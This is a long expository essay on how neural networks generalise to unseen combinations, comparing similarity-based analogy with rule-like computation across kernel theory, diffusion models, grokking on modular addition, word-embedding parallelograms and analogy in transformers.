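When similarity is fixed, we can determine exactly which generalisations are impossible. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) studied inputs made of separate components, such as a shape, a colour and a shading. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red circle is then as similar to a red square as to a blue circle. They regard this as the best case for generalising to new combinations, and the assumption covers very wide networks in the lazy regime.

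Their theorem is that any kernel machine of this kind can only add up values, one for each component and one for each combination of components that occurred in training. Training never changes the weights for an unseen combination, so the prediction for two familiar components that never occurred together is one number for the first plus one for the second.

A table with one missing cell shows what this means.

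| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0 | 1 |
| **Blue** | 1 | ? |

Suppose a table assigns 0 to a red circle and 1 to both a blue circle and a red square. A model that adds up component values predicts 2 for the blue square, because changing red to blue adds 1 and so does changing a circle to a square. If the table follows exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of two conditions holds, the missing value is 0. Three cells don't determine the fourth, so 2 isn't an unreasonable answer. But the model would keep adding even in a larger table with plenty of evidence for exclusive-or.

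The prediction is exactly 2 only if the model represents colours and shapes but not pairs of them. Let *s* be the share of the representation devoted to each of the two components, and 1 − 2*s* the share devoted to the pair. If inputs with nothing in common have a similarity of zero, solving the kernel equations for the table gives a prediction of 2*s*/(1 − 2*s*²). This is 2 when *s* is ½ but only 1.18 when *s* is 0.4. As *s* approaches zero, the model becomes a lookup table and its prediction falls to 0. This matches exclusive-or only because the model outputs 0 for any unfamiliar input. If the labels were −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, exclusive-or would require −1, but the model would predict a value between 0 and 3 for any *s*.

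The same shrinkage affects tasks that addition can solve. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained models to add two hidden numbers from −4 to 4, using only pairs in which at least one number belonged to a chosen set. Part of what the model learned about each training pair went into a value for that particular pair, which was no help with new pairs. They called this a memorization leak. If the chosen set has *p* members and averages zero, every new answer is too small by the factor

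*m* = *ps* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*s*).

With *s* = 0.4 and a training set of pairs that contain a zero, *p* is 1 and *m* is 0.67, so the model's answer to 2 + 4 is 4. If the chosen set is −1, 0 and 1, the answer rises to about 5.1. The formula is the same whether the new numbers lie between the training numbers or beyond them, although people often expect extrapolation to be harder than interpolation.

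Their other failure, shortcut bias, appeared in a task where the context determines which of two features, such as colour and shape, decides an object's category. In the hardest version, the training data left out every object whose colour indicated category 2 and whose shape indicated category 1. A model can then answer 1 whenever colour decides and 2 whenever shape decides, which is correct for two thirds of the training data, and memorise the rest. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for every missing object. A sum of familiar combinations could have solved the task, because every colour and shape had occurred in each context. Depending on how strongly they represented pairs, some kernel machines learned that solution and got all the new objects right, while others learned the shortcut and got none right.

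Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar mistakes in three kinds of deep network (convolutional networks, residual networks and Vision Transformers) trained on images of handwritten digits or small photographs. On the addition task, the networks' answers to new combinations were too small in roughly the way the theory predicts, and larger training sets reduced the shrinkage. Convolutional networks shrank their answers more when the two digits were close together, which also made the internal representation depend more on the particular pair. All three kinds scored worse than chance on the hardest context task and better than chance on easier versions.

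These networks could have learned other ways of combining components, so their agreement with the theory is good evidence that deep networks sometimes generalise as if they used a fixed measure of similarity between examples. But the agreement was mostly qualitative, and a sum of familiar combinations could in principle solve both tasks. A task that such a sum cannot solve would be a more demanding test.

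### When training changes the similarities

One such task is to learn which items are equivalent. A network learns from examples that A matches B and B matches C, and has to infer that A matches C. Adding one value for the first item to one for the second cannot represent equivalence for every pair. The similar-looking task of ordering the items is much easier because a network can give each item a rank and subtract one rank from the other.

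In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, Lippl and Stachenfeld trained small networks on the equivalence task in both regimes. Lazy networks learned the training pairs but failed on new ones, as the theorem implies, while rich networks got the new pairs right. Rich training tends to find solutions with few distinct features, so a single hidden unit served several overlapping pairs and had identical weights for all equivalent items. Once A, B and C had the same weights, the network treated the unseen pair A and C like the pairs it had trained on. One could call this a rule about classes of items, or an analogy between items that training had made almost identical. A convolutional network trained on images of digits also generalised to new pairs, but only when the two digits were far enough apart.

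Rich and lazy networks show a similar contrast on exclusive-or. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) trained both kinds on a version with continuous inputs and held out one region of those inputs. Only the rich networks answered correctly in that region. They had learned to ignore irrelevant variation in the inputs, while the lazy networks had scattered the inputs almost at random through a high-dimensional space.

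The clearest account of the difference concerns judgements of same and different. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan represented each item by a list of *d* random numbers. They trained networks on pairs drawn from a small stock of items and tested them on pairs of entirely new ones. Before training anything, they built a solution by hand with four hidden units. It adds up the numbers in each item to get totals *T*₁ and *T*₂, and calculates

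|*T*₁ + *T*₂| − ρ|*T*₁ − *T*₂|.

For identical items the second term is zero, so the score is positive and the answer is "same". For different items the totals nearly always differ, and a large ρ makes the score negative. With ρ = 10, the network classifies about 94% of different pairs correctly, and increasing ρ can bring this arbitrarily close to 100%. The procedure is a rule because it treats every pair alike and doesn't refer to any stored item.

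Rich networks learned weights with the structure of this solution. Units that supported "same" had parallel weights for the two items, and units that supported "different" had opposite ones. Tong and Pehlevan estimate that five training items are enough for about 97% accuracy on new items, regardless of list length, and simulations closely matched this estimate. A lazy network can't form these weights, so it has to rely on statistical differences, such as the greater spread of the total when both items are the same. Their theory guarantees a low error rate for lazy networks only if the number of training items grows with the square of *d*, so doubling the list length could quadruple the number needed. Simulations also followed this pattern.

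But when Tong and Pehlevan repeated the comparison with images, the network with the most reshaping did worst on photographs from unfamiliar classes, possibly because it had fitted its training photographs too closely.

### Images assembled by local votes

Fixed similarity works much better when it compares small parts of inputs. The best example is the theory of image generators in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024). A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

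With a finite training set, the best possible way of removing noise has an exact formula. At each step, the noisy image moves towards a weighted average of the training images. Each training image's weight is an exponential that falls with its squared distance from the noisy image, divided by the sum of these exponentials over the training set. This is the ratio in Nosofsky's model, apart from the squaring and some rescaling as the noise changes. But the vote is unstable, because moving towards the nearest training image increases that image's weight, which pulls the noisy image closer still. The process ends with an exact copy of a training image, so a diffusion model that learned its task perfectly could only reproduce its training data.

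Kamb and Ganguli looked for constraints that would prevent this, and found two in the design of convolutional networks, which calculate each pixel from a limited neighbourhood and apply the same weights everywhere in the image. The best possible denoiser under both constraints holds a separate vote for every pixel. It compares the patch around the pixel with patches from every position in all the training images, and moves the pixel's value towards those of the centre pixels in the best-matching patches. Distant parts of the picture can follow different training images, so the result is a mosaic that may resemble none of them as a whole.

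The simplest example has only two training images, one all black and the other all white. A vote among whole images can produce only those two, but a vote among patches of three by three pixels can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave it the same starting noise as trained networks and compared each pair of resulting images. The patch size at each stage, which shrinks as the image takes shape, was the only thing they had to take from the trained networks. The table gives the median *r*² for two kinds of convolutional network, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

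| Training images | ResNet | UNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The abstract reports slightly higher values for the best network on two of these sets, 0.95 for CIFAR10 and 0.94 for FashionMNIST. The UNet result for faces comes from a variant of the theory that compares each patch only with patches from the same position. A UNet can use the whole image to determine where a pixel is, which helps with faces because eyes and mouths are usually in similar places.

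The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Models trained on pictures of clothes sometimes produce trousers with three legs, and the theory often predicts the extra leg when given the same starting noise. Late in generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture becomes a leg or background without information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

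This is close to the kind of evidence needed to support the case for analogy, since a simple measure of similarity to training data predicts individual outputs, including errors. It doesn't prove that the network compares patches internally, because a network could produce the same outputs in another way. The evidence is also limited to small images and mostly to networks without attention. When Kamb and Ganguli applied the unchanged theory to a UNet with attention layers, the median *r*² on CIFAR10 fell to 0.77. This was still well above the 0.48 for a vote among whole images, but the network often turned the predicted mosaic into a recognisable object, which the local vote cannot explain.

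### When similarity amounts to a rule

An ordinary distance between pixel values works well for comparing patches, but in modular addition, how similar two sums look is a poor guide to whether their answers match. Modulo 7, the sums 3 + 5 and 3 + 6 differ by only 1 in one number but have different answers, while 3 + 5 and 6 + 2 both equal 1. Kernel machines can still learn modular addition if they also learn what to count as similar.

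In *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), Mallinar and colleagues taught modular addition to an algorithm called a Recursive Feature Machine. It first fits an ordinary kernel machine to the training sums. Then it measures which changes to the inputs affect the predictions most, by averaging products of the predictions' gradients, and adjusts the kernel to give those directions more weight. It repeats these steps many times. Accuracy on held-out sums starts near zero and then rises quickly to 100%, which resembles grokking in neural networks even though the algorithm uses neither a neural network nor gradient descent.

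The features it learned had a block-circulant structure. In a circulant matrix, each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front, so each entry depends only on the difference between its row and column, counted around a clock face. Such matrices are naturally built from the kind of waves that the clock algorithm uses. Mallinar and colleagues also found block-circulant features in neural networks that had learned modular addition, and concluded that feature learning completely determines when accuracy jumps. This fits Kumar and colleagues' interpretation of grokking as a transition from the lazy to the rich regime, cited in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026).

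After training, the Recursive Feature Machine still predicts by adding up similarities to stored examples, yet it gets every held-out sum right, as a rule would. This could happen if, for example, the distance between two pairs of numbers were zero when their sums agreed modulo 7, and large otherwise. A vote on 3 + 5 would then count only pairs such as 6 + 2 and 4 + 4, which all have the answer 1. The vote would be trivial because calculating the distances would already include doing the addition. The features in Mallinar and colleagues' experiment are less direct, but they too contain most of what the machine has learned about the task.

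Psychologists faced this problem much earlier, and in 1998 Ulrike Hahn and Nick Chater tried to state exactly how rules and similarity differ. In their account, the difference lies in how the mind matches a new item with stored information. A rule has an abstract condition, such as "begins with a vowel", which the item must meet completely. When the mind uses similarity, it compares the item with something equally specific, such as the word *umbrella*, and a partial match is enough. This account separates the clear cases but allows mixtures, such as a partial match with an abstract description. Hahn and Chater also argued that many experiments that seemed to favour one side were less conclusive than psychologists had assumed, although several kinds of evidence together might be persuasive.

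Emmanuel Pothos went further in 2005 and proposed that rules are themselves a kind of similarity. On his account, people call a comparison a rule when it involves only one or very few of an item's properties, and overall similarity when it involves most of them, with a continuum in between. In Nosofsky's model, for example, suppose all the attention weight falls on whether a noun begins with a vowel letter, and *c* is large. *Ombrel* is then at distance zero from every such noun and far from all the others. It gets "an" because most nouns in that group do, and it no longer matters that *umbrella* looks more like it than *apple* does.

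Modular addition doesn't fit Pothos's continuum as easily, because the answer depends on both numbers in full. The comparison involves only one property if the sum itself counts as a property, and the network has to compute that sum before it can compare examples by it. This seems to me the main weakness of treating rules as narrow similarity, because much of applying a rule may consist of computing the property to be compared, which a theory of voting doesn't explain.

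The kernel machine that learned modular addition still uses similarity by Hahn and Chater's criterion, because it compares each new sum with specific stored ones, but it is close to the rule end of Pothos's continuum. Both descriptions predict the same calculation and the same answers, so no experiment on this machine could distinguish between them.

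## Filling gaps through the geometry of representations

A network can also answer an unseen input correctly without comparing it with stored examples, if training has arranged the embeddings so that the input produces exactly the same internal state as a familiar one. The rest of the network then gives both inputs the same answer. The best-studied arrangement of this kind is the parallelogram of relational analogy.

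### Parallelograms in addition

The simplest example comes from Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*. Their network adds whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1. Each number *i* has an embedding Eᵢ. To add *i* and *j*, the network adds the two embeddings and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that turns it into an answer:

answer(*i*, *j*) = Dec(Eᵢ + Eⱼ).

The model is designed to add embeddings together, but the embeddings start at random, so at first 3 is no more likely to be near 4 than near 9. The possible answers are arbitrary symbols, and the decoder has to learn each one from examples.

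Suppose *p* is 10 and the training data include 2 + 5 = 7 but not 3 + 4. If E₂ + E₅ = E₃ + E₄, the decoder receives the same input for both sums, so it also outputs 7 for 3 + 4. The step from E₂ to E₃ then equals the step from E₄ to E₅, so the four embeddings are the corners of a parallelogram, or of a flattened one if they all lie on a line.

Let P₀ be the set of all combinations (*i*, *j*, *m*, *n*) in which *i* + *j* and *m* + *n* are different sums with the same total. The parallelogram set P(R) of a representation R contains the combinations whose embeddings match:

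|Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ| ≤ δ,

where δ is a small tolerance. The representation quality index is the share that match, |P(R)| / |P₀|. When *p* is 10, there are 55 sums (counting *i* + *j* and *j* + *i* as one) and 70 combinations in P₀. Six of the 70 belong to the total 7, because there are six ways to choose two of the sums 0 + 7, 1 + 6, 2 + 5 and 3 + 4.

This index doesn't depend on which sums the network saw in training. To predict accuracy, Liu and colleagues enlarge the training set D with every sum that forms a parallelogram with a sum already in it:

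D⁺ = D ∪ {(*i*, *j*) : (*i*, *j*, *m*, *n*) ∈ P(R) for some (*m*, *n*) ∈ D}.

The predicted accuracy is the number of sums in D⁺ divided by the number of all sums.

If the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, so that Eₖ = *a* + *kb*, then Eᵢ + Eⱼ = 2*a* + (*i* + *j*)*b*, which depends only on the total *i* + *j*. All 70 parallelograms therefore hold, and the index is 1. Training on one sum for each of the 19 totals from 0 to 18 is then enough for a predicted accuracy of 100%. The training set must include 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 8 + 9 and 9 + 9, because each is the only sum with its total.

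Now suppose that every number *k* sits at position *k* except 4, which sits at 4.6. The table shows which totals this affects for one possible training set.

| Total | Sum in training | Unseen sums lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 + 4 | 1 + 3, 2 + 2 |
| 5 | 0 + 5 | 1 + 4 |
| 6 | 0 + 6 | 2 + 4 |
| 7 | 2 + 5 | 3 + 4 |
| 8 | 0 + 8 | 4 + 4 |
| 9 | 0 + 9 | 4 + 5 |
| 10 | 1 + 9 | 4 + 6 |
| 11 | 2 + 9 | 4 + 7 |
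| 12 | 3 + 9 | 4 + 8 |
| 13 | 4 + 9 | 5 + 8, 6 + 7 |

The sum 3 + 4 now lands on 7.6, while 2 + 5 is still at 7. Some sums without a 4 are lost too. For example, 1 + 3 is still at 4, but the only training example with that total, 0 + 4, has moved to 4.6. In all, the network loses 12 of its 36 unseen sums, and the predicted accuracy falls to 43 out of 55, or 78%. The quality index falls further, to 0.57, because 30 of the 70 parallelograms involve 4.

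A lost answer can still be right, because the decoder also produces output between the points it trained on. If it gave the answer of the nearest training point, it would still get 1 + 3 right but would answer 3 + 4 with 8. This would be similarity-based analogy, which the predicted accuracy doesn't account for.

Even so, the prediction agreed well with the measured accuracy of networks trained on different shares of the data. In an example with eleven numbers, a network with a quality index of 0.6 got 90% of held-out sums right, while one that had only memorised its training data had an index of 0 and got 10% right.

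### How training produces the line

If the training data contains two sums with the same total, i + j = m + n, the decoder has to give the same answer to both. If the decoder always gives different outputs for different inputs, this requires Eᵢ + Eⱼ = Eₘ + Eₙ, which means the four numbers' embeddings form a parallelogram.

These parallelograms also imply others. With six numbers, training on 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 gives E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃, and training on 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 gives E₁ + E₅ = E₂ + E₄. Adding the two equations and cancelling the shared terms leaves E₀ + E₅ = E₂ + E₃. A network that has also learned 0 + 5 will therefore get 2 + 3 right, even if 0 + 5 was the only sum with the total 5 in its training data.

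With enough equations of this kind, only an evenly spaced line satisfies them all. For ten numbers, Liu and colleagues predicted that random training sets would usually contain enough equations at around 40% of the data, or 22 of the 55 sums. Their trained networks showed a transition at about the same fraction.

They also predicted how fast the line would form. In their simplified theory, the embeddings move to reduce the average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|² over the parallelograms that the training data imply, relative to the overall size of the embeddings. Each departure from the line then shrinks exponentially, and the one that shrinks most slowly determines how long the network takes to generalise. With too little data, some departures never shrink. Above the threshold, more data generally makes the slowest one shrink faster, and the real networks followed this trend.

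However, if the decoder learns much faster than the embeddings move, it fits each training sum separately and the network only memorises. A range of settings between memorisation and prompt generalisation produces grokking, in which the network generalises after a delay.

The quality index can miss structure that lets a network generalise. A network with high-dimensional embeddings might arrange the numbers evenly along one direction and at random along the others. Its index would be near zero, but it could still generalise if the decoder ignored the random directions. A decoder can also give the same answer for a whole region of inputs, as in the slices of the pizza algorithm, so two pairs of numbers can get the same answer without their embeddings forming an ordinary parallelogram.

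### Is a number line a rule?

There is a good case that evenly spaced embeddings already are the rule for addition. Once the numbers lie evenly along a line, the network treats every pair alike, and many different training sets lead to the same line. The designers supplied the operation of adding, so the network only had to discover the order and spacing of the numbers. The clock algorithm, a standard example of a rule, also relies on the arrangement of embeddings.

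But the line only determines which sums have the same answer, and the network has to learn each answer from an example. With six numbers, the sums 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 4, 1 + 3, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 are enough to force a perfect line. They cover only the totals 2, 4 and 6, so the enlarged training set contains 8 of the 21 sums. The network can't answer 2 + 3 because its decoder was never trained to produce a 5. This isn't a defect of the network, since no learner could know the symbol for 5 without an example.

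The case for a rule is weaker when the line is imperfect. The network with 4 out of place usually gives equal answers to sums with equal totals, but no part of it represents that principle and its exceptions. It has only ten positions, each learned from many training examples. This is probably the closest published candidate for a meta-rule in Vaintrob's sense, although it isn't his example.

Whether the network seems to follow a rule may also depend on how much data it had. When the training data determine the line several times over, leaving out one sum changes nothing as long as another sum with the same total remains. Near the 40% threshold, the missing sum may have been the only one that fixed a number's position, and many answers could change without it. Retraining without particular examples would therefore suggest that the network with more data follows a rule and the one with less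 depends on exemplars, even though both have the same design.

### Word analogies

Parallelograms also appear in networks that nobody trained to add or complete analogies. Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns word embeddings by pulling together words that occur near each other in text and pushing random pairs apart. In the resulting embeddings, king − man + woman is close to queen.

Theorists have long looked to word co-occurrence to explain why analogous word pairs form parallel lines in vector space. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) relates the distance between two word vectors to how often the words occur together. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) shows that pulling vectors together and pushing them apart based on co-occurrence is enough to make the lines parallel.

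*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives the parallelograms from a simple model of language. In the model, each word is a list of yes/no attributes, such as royal or female, and each attribute independently affects how often the word occurs with other words. Suppose that sharing an attribute's value multiplies the chance rate at which two words occur together by 1.5, and differing on it multiplies that rate by 0.5. King and queen share royalty but not gender, so they occur together 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as often as chance. King and woman differ on both, so they occur together 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 times as often as chance.

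The logarithm of this factor is called pointwise mutual information. Since logarithms turn products into sums, each attribute now makes its own separate contribution, and the embedding can give it a separate axis. In this example, apart from a constant that is the same for every pair, the words have these positions:

| | Royal axis | Female axis |
|---|---|---|
| King | 0.74 | −0.74 |
| Queen | 0.74 | 0.74 |
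| Man | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| Woman | −0.74 | 0.74 |

Subtracting man from king and adding woman gives (0.74, 0.74), exactly the vector for queen. The same holds for any number of attributes. If the embeddings fit the raw factors instead of their logarithms, extra directions appear for combinations such as "royal and female", and these can distort the parallelograms as the embeddings gain dimensions.

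The model also explains the surprising 2020 finding by Chiang and colleagues that word analogies still hold after the co-occurrences of the pairs they involve, such as king with queen and man with woman, are removed. Removing these pairs hardly matters in the model because each word's position also depends on its co-occurrence with thousands of others. When Korchinski and colleagues removed the matching pairs from Wikipedia's co-occurrence counts, one family of analogies at a time, accuracy on the standard analogy questions barely fell.

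So the relation between king and queen doesn't depend on any text that contains both words. In this respect it resembles a rule, which could be learned from many different sets of examples. But real words are more complicated than those in the model. A word such as *bank* has several meanings, and some attributes apply only to words that have another attribute.

A second theory describes how such directions form during training. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's measure of error with a simpler approximation. Training then amounts to finding embeddings W for which WWᵀ is close to a table M with the entries

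M(*i*, *j*) = 2(*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / (*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ).

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* together, and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ is what that probability would be if words occurred independently. M is close to pointwise mutual information for moderate values, but it never goes below −2, whereas pointwise mutual information becomes infinitely negative for words that never occur together.

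The network learns the main directions of this table one after another. A direction of strength λ that starts with size *s*² appears after a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/*s*²). If *s*² is 0.0001, a direction of strength 10 appears after about 1.2 units of time, and one of strength 1 after about 9.2. When Karkada and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, the strongest directions represented recognisable topics. They used the same theory to describe how more abstract concepts of the kind that support analogies emerge during training.

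Concepts that vary continuously form curves instead of parallelograms. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) shows that the months form a circle because how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. The circle can survive even when every sentence containing two months is removed, because many other words also vary with the season. These circles resemble those that networks learn for modular addition, but they appear even in simple word embeddings not trained on arithmetic. Finding one in a language model is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned an arithmetic algorithm.

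### What the usual test leaves out

The standard test of word analogies looks for the word closest to king − man + woman but excludes king, man and woman as answers. Tal Linzen pointed out in 2016 that this is a serious weakness, because without the exclusion the closest word is often one of those three.

Suppose man is at (0, 0), woman at (0.2, 0.2), king at (3, 0) and queen at (3.1, 0.6). Then king − man + woman gives (3.2, 0.2), which is 0.28 from king and 0.41 from queen. The closest word is king, and the test returns queen only because it excludes king. The steps from man to woman and from king to queen point in quite different directions, so the four words don't form a parallelogram.

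A correct answer on this test may therefore show only that queen is the nearest remaining word to king. One control is to ignore man and woman and choose king's nearest neighbour. If that gives the right answer as often, the test has measured similarity rather than the relation between the words.

This objection applies less to the theory of Korchinski and colleagues. The parallelograms in their model are exact, so the calculation gives the answer itself, whether or not the input words are excluded. They also measure accuracy by searching the whole vocabulary, including the input words.

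With word2vec, though, the experimenter rather than the model completes the analogy, by subtracting and adding word vectors after training. Word analogies are therefore evidence of what representations contain, but a network would need another mechanism to use the parallelogram when it answers a question.

### Two families and two alphabets

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, such as Jennifer and father, the network had to name the relative, in this case Andrew. There were 52 such facts about each family. The network learned to represent people in corresponding positions similarly, even though no person belonged to both trees, and this could help it infer facts it had not been taught.

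Lampinen and colleagues reduced the problem to a few letters. Their network had to learn which consonants can come before R and L at the start of a word. P can come before either letter, D only before R (as in "draw"), and S only before L. The Greek letters ρ and λ follow the same pattern with π, δ and σ. The two alphabets have no inputs or outputs in common, but they share the network's hidden units.

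In about 75% of runs, the network found a solution that used the correspondence. The table shows the values the network computes just before the last step, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Consonant before it | Input R | Input L | Input ρ | Input λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **D** | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **S** | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **π** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **δ** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
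| **σ** | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column for R minus the column for L equals the column for ρ minus the column for λ, so the four letters form a parallelogram. The last step turns every −1 into 0, which hides the parallelogram. Two hidden units are enough because both alphabets use the same distinction. By the same analysis, a linear network, which lacks the last step, needs three.

The network in these runs had four hidden units, enough to learn the alphabets separately, but it often didn't. The explanation starts midway through training, when the network has learned which consonants belong to which alphabet but doesn't yet distinguish R from L. For R, it outputs 0.5 for both D and S, when the correct values are 1 and 0, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

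Suppose a hidden unit happens to respond positively to R and ρ and negatively to L and λ. Training strengthens its connections to D and δ and weakens those to S and σ. If this moves D to 0.6 and S to 0.4, it also moves δ to 0.1 and σ to −0.1, which should both be 0. The error is now 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.34, because it has fallen much more in the right alphabet than it has risen in the wrong one. If all the change came from this unit, the error would keep falling until the shift reached 0.25.

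A linear network also starts to share structure at this stage, but it must later give it up to remove the remaining errors. The nonlinear network can keep the shared distinction by pushing the unwanted outputs to zero or below. The analogy appears simply because it reduces the error.

Lampinen and colleagues then returned to Hinton's families, this time with separate inputs for the English and Italian relationships. They trained 100 networks and analysed the main patterns in the connections from the inputs. Every network had at least one pattern that matched corresponding members of the two families more closely than chance would explain, and the median network had four. If the matches were accidental, about 54% of the networks would have had none.

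However, the two trees also match if one of them is flipped from left to right and the sexes are swapped. The networks learned elements of this second correspondence about as often as elements of the intended one, and often combined parts of both. The analysis examined representations and didn't test whether the networks answered unseen questions correctly, so it doesn't show how much the mixture helped or hurt.

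### Analogy in transformers

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, tested whether a model can infer correspondences it wasn't shown. Their standard task has two groups of ten items. Each ordered pair in the first group has a random label for its relation, and the second group has the same pattern of labels, so if label 17 leads from A to B, it also leads from A's counterpart to B's counterpart. A small transformer learns these relations and nine of the ten correspondences between the groups, each stated with a special symbol *f*. It then has to infer the tenth.

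The task also contains two-step facts, such as where following label 17 and then label 42 leads. Answering questions about them requires chaining facts, which is close to rule composition. In training, the transformer first memorised the facts it saw, then answered unseen two-step questions, and later found unseen counterparts. Chaining also behaved differently from analogy in several experiments. Withholding more two-step facts hardly affected analogy, and withholding more correspondences hardly affected chaining.

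Analogy was also much more fragile than chaining. Chaining improved steadily with model size, but analogy almost never appeared at a width of 64, was more likely at 128 and 256, and became harder to learn again at 512. Moderate weight decay made analogy appear sooner, while strong weight decay prevented it without affecting chaining. Deeper models did badly at first, but a better learning rate restored their performance, so tuning was at least part of the problem.

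Analogy also depended on the data. It did not appear when there were only 100 different labels, when many of the facts within each group were missing, or when 90% of the correspondences were withheld. When the second group was an imperfect copy of the first, accuracy fell as the number of wrong labels rose.

The effect of the labels suggests that the transformer may be matching items by their shared contexts, which is simpler than comparing two whole systems of relations. With the standard 10,000 labels, about 99% of the facts in a group have a label that no other fact in that group has, compared with about 44% when there are only 100 labels. A unique label practically identifies the matching fact in the other group, so an item and its counterpart appear with the same distinctive labels, much as related words appear in similar contexts in text.

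Minegishi and colleagues traced the ability to two changes in the model. First, the embeddings of counterparts moved closer together. They measured this with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between counterparts, and it fell before the answers improved. Second, the attention at *f* increasingly drew on the item before it, so that the model could add the two embeddings:

counterpart ≈ item + *f*.

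This is the same step as going from king to queen, but here the model performs it. If the same *f* works for every item, any two items and their counterparts form a parallelogram.

The energy is an imperfect measure of this, because moving the whole second group a long way in one direction would greatly increase it but leave every parallelogram intact. The researchers therefore also measured how closely the step from each item to its counterpart matched the direction of *f*, and this agreement rose with performance.

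With 1,000 labels, the transformer learned the analogy but gradually lost it as training continued, even though it still got its training data right. The energy rose again during this loss. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that fitting the training data too closely destroyed the alignment.

They then looked for the same signs in Gemma 2, a family of language models from 2024. The prompt stated that relation *a* leads from item 1 to item 2 and *b* from 1 to 3, and that *a* leads from 6 to 4 and *b* from 6 to 7. The model had to predict which item corresponds to 3, given that 1 corresponds to 6. The smaller model, with two billion parameters, gave the right answer, 7, a probability of 74%. When the prompt used the notation of the training experiments, that probability fell to 27%, and the model gave 6 a higher probability than 7. Without the markers around each item, the probability of 7 was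 9%.

In both sizes of Gemma 2 tested, the representations of counterparts moved closer together in the later layers, and the probability of the right answer rose at about the same point. Llama models showed a similar pattern, as did the larger Gemma model on E-KAR, a set of 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language.

Most of this evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, so alignment could accompany the right answer without causing it. Testing this would require disturbing the alignment inside a working model and checking whether the answers change as predicted.

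Other work on analogy in transformers may study something different. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) defines analogical reasoning as inferring that two things with some properties in common probably share another, which is closer to similarity-based analogy than to a correspondence between two systems of relations.

Researchers can also build the parallelogram into a network. *On the Geometry of Analogical Reasoning in Latent Space* (Dats, 2026) does this for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which a few examples show how to transform coloured grids. The network subtracts the representation of each example's input from that of its output, averages these differences, and adds the average to the representation of a new input. It generalised better than comparable methods that relied on attention. This is evidence that the geometry helps with such puzzles, but ordinary transformers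 may solve them in another way.

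## Analogy from examples in the prompt

A language model can also answer by analogy with examples in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns from the text it is processing while its parameters stay fixed. In-weights learning happens during training and is stored in the parameters. Examples in a prompt are much easier to study than training examples, because an experimenter can delete *umbrella* from the prompt and run the model again to see whether that word affected the answer to *ombrel*.

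### How attention compares items

Transformers compare the items in a prompt through attention, which small units called attention heads carry out in parallel. At each position in the text, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It matches the current position with earlier ones by taking the dot product of its query with each earlier key. It turns these scores into weights in the same way as a network turns logits into probabilities. Finally, it copies the earlier values to the current position in those proportions:

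output = Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ).

Suppose a prompt gives "an" for *umbrella* and *omelette* and "a" for *uniform*, and the model has to choose the article for *ombrel*. If the attention scores for the three example words are 3, 2 and 1, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the head's output is about 91% "an".

This is nearly the same vote as in Nosofsky's model, except that training sets the queries and keys, so a head can learn which properties to compare and how strongly to favour the closest matches. If all three scores were ten times as large, *umbrella* would get over 99.9% of the weight. A head can therefore average over many similar items or look up the single best match.

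### Induction heads

The best-known use of this mechanism is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. If a text contains the invented name "Zorvan Plick" and later "Zorvan" again, the head predicts "Plick". This usually takes two heads. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of "Plick" also records that "Zorvan" came before it. The induction head then matches the new "Zorvan" with that record and copies "Plick".

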